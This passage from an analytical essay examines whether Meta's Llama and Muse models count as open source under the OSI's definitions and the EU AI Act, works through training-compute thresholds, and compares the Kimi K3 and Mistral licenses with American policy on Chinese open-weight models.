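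The OSI and Mowshowitz also both dislike the restrictions in Llama's license, but for different reasons. The OSI thinks developers should decide for themselves how to use a technology, so it would object even if everyone obeyed Meta's terms. Mowshowitz's complaint is about unfair competition, and it depends on his expectation that foreign rivals will ignore the restrictions.

The OSI and Mowshowitz would disagree most sharply over a dangerous model with a fully open source license. If a laboratory published the world's most capable model under Apache 2.0, with all its code and training data, the OSI would have to call it open source. Mowshowitz would probably be more alarmed than he was by Llama, because the laboratory would have given away its methods as well as its weights. The OSI began its 2023 criticism of Meta by welcoming the fact that the company was lowering barriers to powerful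 AI systems, but Mowshowitz would keep some of those barriers.

### Muse Glimmer by the OSI's standards

Muse Glimmer shows how the OSI's two standards differ. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reports that Meta is "open sourcing the model weights" under Apache 2.0, and the phrase is correct for the weights. The OSI approved Apache 2.0 long ago, so the objections under points 5, 6 and 7 don't apply to Muse Glimmer, though they do apply to Muse Spark Open because of its restrictive license.

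The OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) requires an open source license and enough information about training for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta trained Glimmer on data generated by its proprietary Muse Spark models, then trained it in two more rounds, one for long prompts and reasoning and the other for work as an agent. That outline gives far too little detail to meet the requirement. Meta would have to publish the training code and explain how it produced and filtered the data, including what it asked Muse Spark to write. Unless it does, Glimmer is an open-weight model under an open source license and does not meet the OSAID.

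Rebuilding Glimmer has become somewhat easier since October, because anyone can now download Muse Spark Open and generate text with it, but the recipe is still missing. The usual excuse for withholding data is weaker for Meta than for the hospital. Text generated by Meta's own models contains no patient records, unless private material went into the prompts, and Meta would need permission from fewer outside owners to publish it. If Maffulli is right that the OSAID requires developers to release whatever data they can legally share, Meta might have to publish much of Glimmer's training set to qualify.

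## What the label changes in law and policy

The OSI can't make companies follow its definitions, but a legislature can attach legal consequences to the words "open source". The European Union did so in its AI Act, which reduces the duties of companies that release models under a "free and open-source licence". Most other rules and proposals that affect Llama depend instead on factors such as how much computation went into training or the developer's home country.

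### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which include most language models. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build the models into their products, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

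A free and open-source license exempts a developer from both documentation duties and from appointing a representative, as long as the developer publishes the weights and describes the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains, publishing a model under such a license doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer respected copyright. The exemption remains in the Act's current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026.

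The exemption depends on a model's license terms, not on whether its developer calls it open source. The European Commission's July guidelines (2025) list terms that disqualify a license, including "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds", such as requiring a company to get an additional license once its monthly users exceed a certain number. The Llama license almost certainly fails on this point. Meta could point to its release-date rule, but the cap is still a restriction triggered by user numbers. The Commission doesn't name Llama in its discussion of licenses, and only the EU's courts can give a binding reading of the Act.

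Meta's use policy is harder to judge. The Commission says a license must generally permit use for any purpose, but it accepts safety restrictions if they are proportionate to a significant risk and don't unfairly target particular groups. The ban on using Llama to run power grids might qualify as a safety restriction, or it might be too broad because it applies no matter how careful the electric company is.

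The Commission is more lenient than the OSI on this point. A license that added a ban on designing biological weapons to Apache 2.0 would probably count as free and open-source under the AI Act, but it would fail point 6 of the Open Source Definition. The Act also doesn't require developers to release their training code, as the OSAID does. Muse Glimmer could therefore qualify for the exemption in Europe without meeting the OSI's standard for AI.

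Refusing to license Llama 4 to developers in the EU doesn't clearly exempt Meta from the Act either. Under the guidelines, a developer is still responsible for a model that reaches Europe inside someone else's product, unless the developer has unequivocally excluded such products from the European market. Meta lets American companies sell products containing Llama 4 in Europe, so it appears to remain responsible for the model.

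### Why the license stops mattering for the largest models

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for those with the most powerful capabilities. Their developers have all the ordinary duties and must also notify the Commission and work to keep the model safe and secure. The European Commission's *Article 51* still has the original test, under which a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can dispute the presumption, but the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have removed the danger. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

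A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the European threshold. If Meta re-released the model under Apache 2.0, it would resolve the OSI's objections to the license but would still have to meet every obligation in Article 53.

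SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, set a higher threshold. It would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm from models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38% of the threshold number of operations, so the bill would not have covered it. The bill could have covered a larger successor, and an open source license would not have exempted that model.

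The next table applies the thresholds to all three sizes of Llama 3.1. The figures for the smaller two are estimates from the same formula, assuming 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Operations in training | Above the EU's 10^25? | Could an open source license lift the EU documentation duties? | Above SB 1047's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 7 × 10^23 | No | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | About 6 × 10^24 | No | Yes | No |
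| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |

All three models were trained with more than 10^23 operations, the level at which a model that generates language can count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The license therefore matters in Europe for the 8B and 70B models, and the one Meta chose probably disqualifies them from the exemption.

Under the guidelines, developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, including Meta's Llama 3.1, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Commission's power to fine began on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

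### Willison's theory about Meta's wording

The European exemption may help explain why Meta insisted on the words "open source", a theory that Willison (2025) had heard elsewhere and passed on in *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source because of the EU AI act*. He used a language model to find the Act's passages on open source and checked several of them himself. The Act describes the freedoms a license must give but doesn't mention the OSI or list approved licenses. It has a separate exemption for finished AI systems under free and open-source licenses, except high-risk systems and a few other categories. Willison stressed that he is not a lawyer, but found it credible that the exemptions were part of Meta's motive.

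The idea that the EU AI Act explains Meta's use of the term "open source" is a conjecture, and the timing counts against it. Willison added an update with an objection from RedMonk analyst O'Grady that Meta had misused the term long before the Act existed. O'Grady's example was the custom license that the company, then called Facebook, had used in 2017 for React, its toolkit for building web pages. Meta also called Llama 2 open source in July 2023, a year before the Act's final text came out, although the EU was already negotiating it.

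The theory also gives Meta little to gain. No exemption was available for the 405B model. For the smaller models, Meta would have avoided some paperwork and having to appoint a representative, a light burden for a company with large offices in Europe. When Willison wrote in April 2025, a lawyer could still have argued that the Llama license qualified, but the Commission's guidelines made that much harder three months later. It is easier to believe a looser version of the theory, in which Meta hoped that lawmakers who thought of Llama as open source would treat it gently.

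### American policy on open models

American officials have mostly used "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put both terms in one heading and described both kinds of model as free for anyone to download and modify. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Congress to support more "open-source" AI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

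Policy researchers distinguish the terms by what the developer discloses. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) defines open models as those with released weights, and reserves "fully open-source" for models that come with code and training data too. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* makes a similar distinction. By this standard, Llama is open-weight rather than fully open-source because Meta keeps its data and methods private, which is also Mowshowitz's reason for objecting to the label. The user-count cap doesn't affect this classification.

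In Congress, the developer's nationality can matter more than the license or the disclosures. A House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on September 1, 2026. It would have the Commerce Department promote "qualified" American open models and compare them with models from foreign adversaries. The bill's sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), describes a qualified model as one that US persons develop and make available, and he mentions no license test in his summary. Llama would presumably qualify, even though the OSI says it isn't open source. A DeepSeek model would not qualify even under the MIT license, which the OSI approves, because DeepSeek is Chinese.

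The Trump administration has tried to encourage open models at home while acting against Chinese developers. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported in July that the administration had considered adding Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, which restricts American firms' dealings with the foreign organizations on it. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg asked for fewer hurdles for American open models.

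On November 20, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. The chairs' examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation began in April, when the committees wrote to companies. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reported that the three firms used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairs found that Chinese models were spreading because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. They recommended an American open-weight program and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

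The chairs wrote about "open-weight" models, while an outside expert whom Smalley interviewed called the same models "open-source". The choice of term does not affect the recommendations, which depend on where a model comes from. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, also used "open-weight" when it asked lawmakers to preserve access to such models.

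In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a company can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and pass it on inside other products without saying where it came from. Llama's naming rule, one of the terms Mowshowitz objects to, would help prevent this, at least among businesses that obey it.

### Kimi K3 and other custom licenses

Meta isn't the only company that publishes weights under terms of its own. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The license on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page starts like the MIT license and then adds conditions based on size:

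- A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.
- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to companies that get the model through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

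The first threshold counts all of a group's revenue. A retailer that earns $500 million from its shops and $100,000 from renting out language models needs an agreement, while a bank that doesn't rent out models doesn't need one. Llama's license sets a single test date, but K3's doesn't. A hosting start-up that takes in $1.5 million a month can therefore use K3 without an agreement, but will need one from Moonshot if its income grows to $1.7 million a month and stays there for a year.

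These conditions fail point 5 of the Open Source Definition for the same reason as Llama's cap, and the Commission's guidelines would probably disqualify the license too. Meta chose similar terms three months later for Muse Spark Open, including the same $20 million figure. The French company Mistral had set stricter terms in December 2025 for its coding model Devstral 2. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, quotes a clause that gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

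Moonshot doesn't call K3 open source. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave it credit for consistently writing "open weight". But others still call Chinese models as a group "open source", as Axios did in its report on the Entity List. A business owner who reads such coverage could easily assume that K3 is free for any use, so more careful wording by developers solves only part of the problem.

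A model's license terms can have policy consequences, whatever people call the model. A company can host a model under the MIT license without dealing with the developer. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, the K3 license changes Moonshot's legal relationship with the companies that host its model, and with it their regulatory risk. If the US government restricted business with Moonshot, an American host that had signed an agreement with Moonshot and owed it money would be more exposed than one that had only downloaded a file.

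The House chairs also cited the new license terms, which make some large commercial users negotiate separately, as a sign that Chinese models that are cheap to adopt may become expensive once users depend on them. Meta put such a clause in the Llama 2 license in 2023, so the worry about dependence applies to American models too.

### What policymakers need to know

Mowshowitz says the policy dispute is about limits on the most capable open models, not about whether open models should exist at all. SB 1047 fits that description because its threshold was well above the largest Llama 3.1 model. Such a limit depends mainly on what a model can do and whether people can download it.

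This supports the view that policymakers can ignore the argument over the label. The opposing worry is that calling Llama "open source" gives it goodwill that other software earned under more generous terms. The comparison with that software is certainly useful to Meta. In July 2026, Meta joined Microsoft, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and others in signing Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s and the software that now supports most of the internet, then argues against premature restrictions on open models.

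The signatories made that argument while calling the models "open-weight" throughout. Correcting the label would remove less of the goodwill than critics might hope, because supporters can cite the history of open source software without calling the models open source. The comparison with that software is weakest in the letter's promise that organizations can deploy open-weight models wherever their business requires, because Meta's licenses forbid some of those deployments.

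For questions about competition and supply, then, lawmakers need to know the license terms as well as whether the weights are available. Suppose Congress followed the House chairs' advice and barred Chinese models from sensitive infrastructure. An electric company that ran its grid with one and wanted an American replacement could not legally use Muse Spark Open, Meta's largest open-weight model, because its license prohibits use in critical infrastructure. The company could legally switch to Muse Glimmer, which is far smaller.
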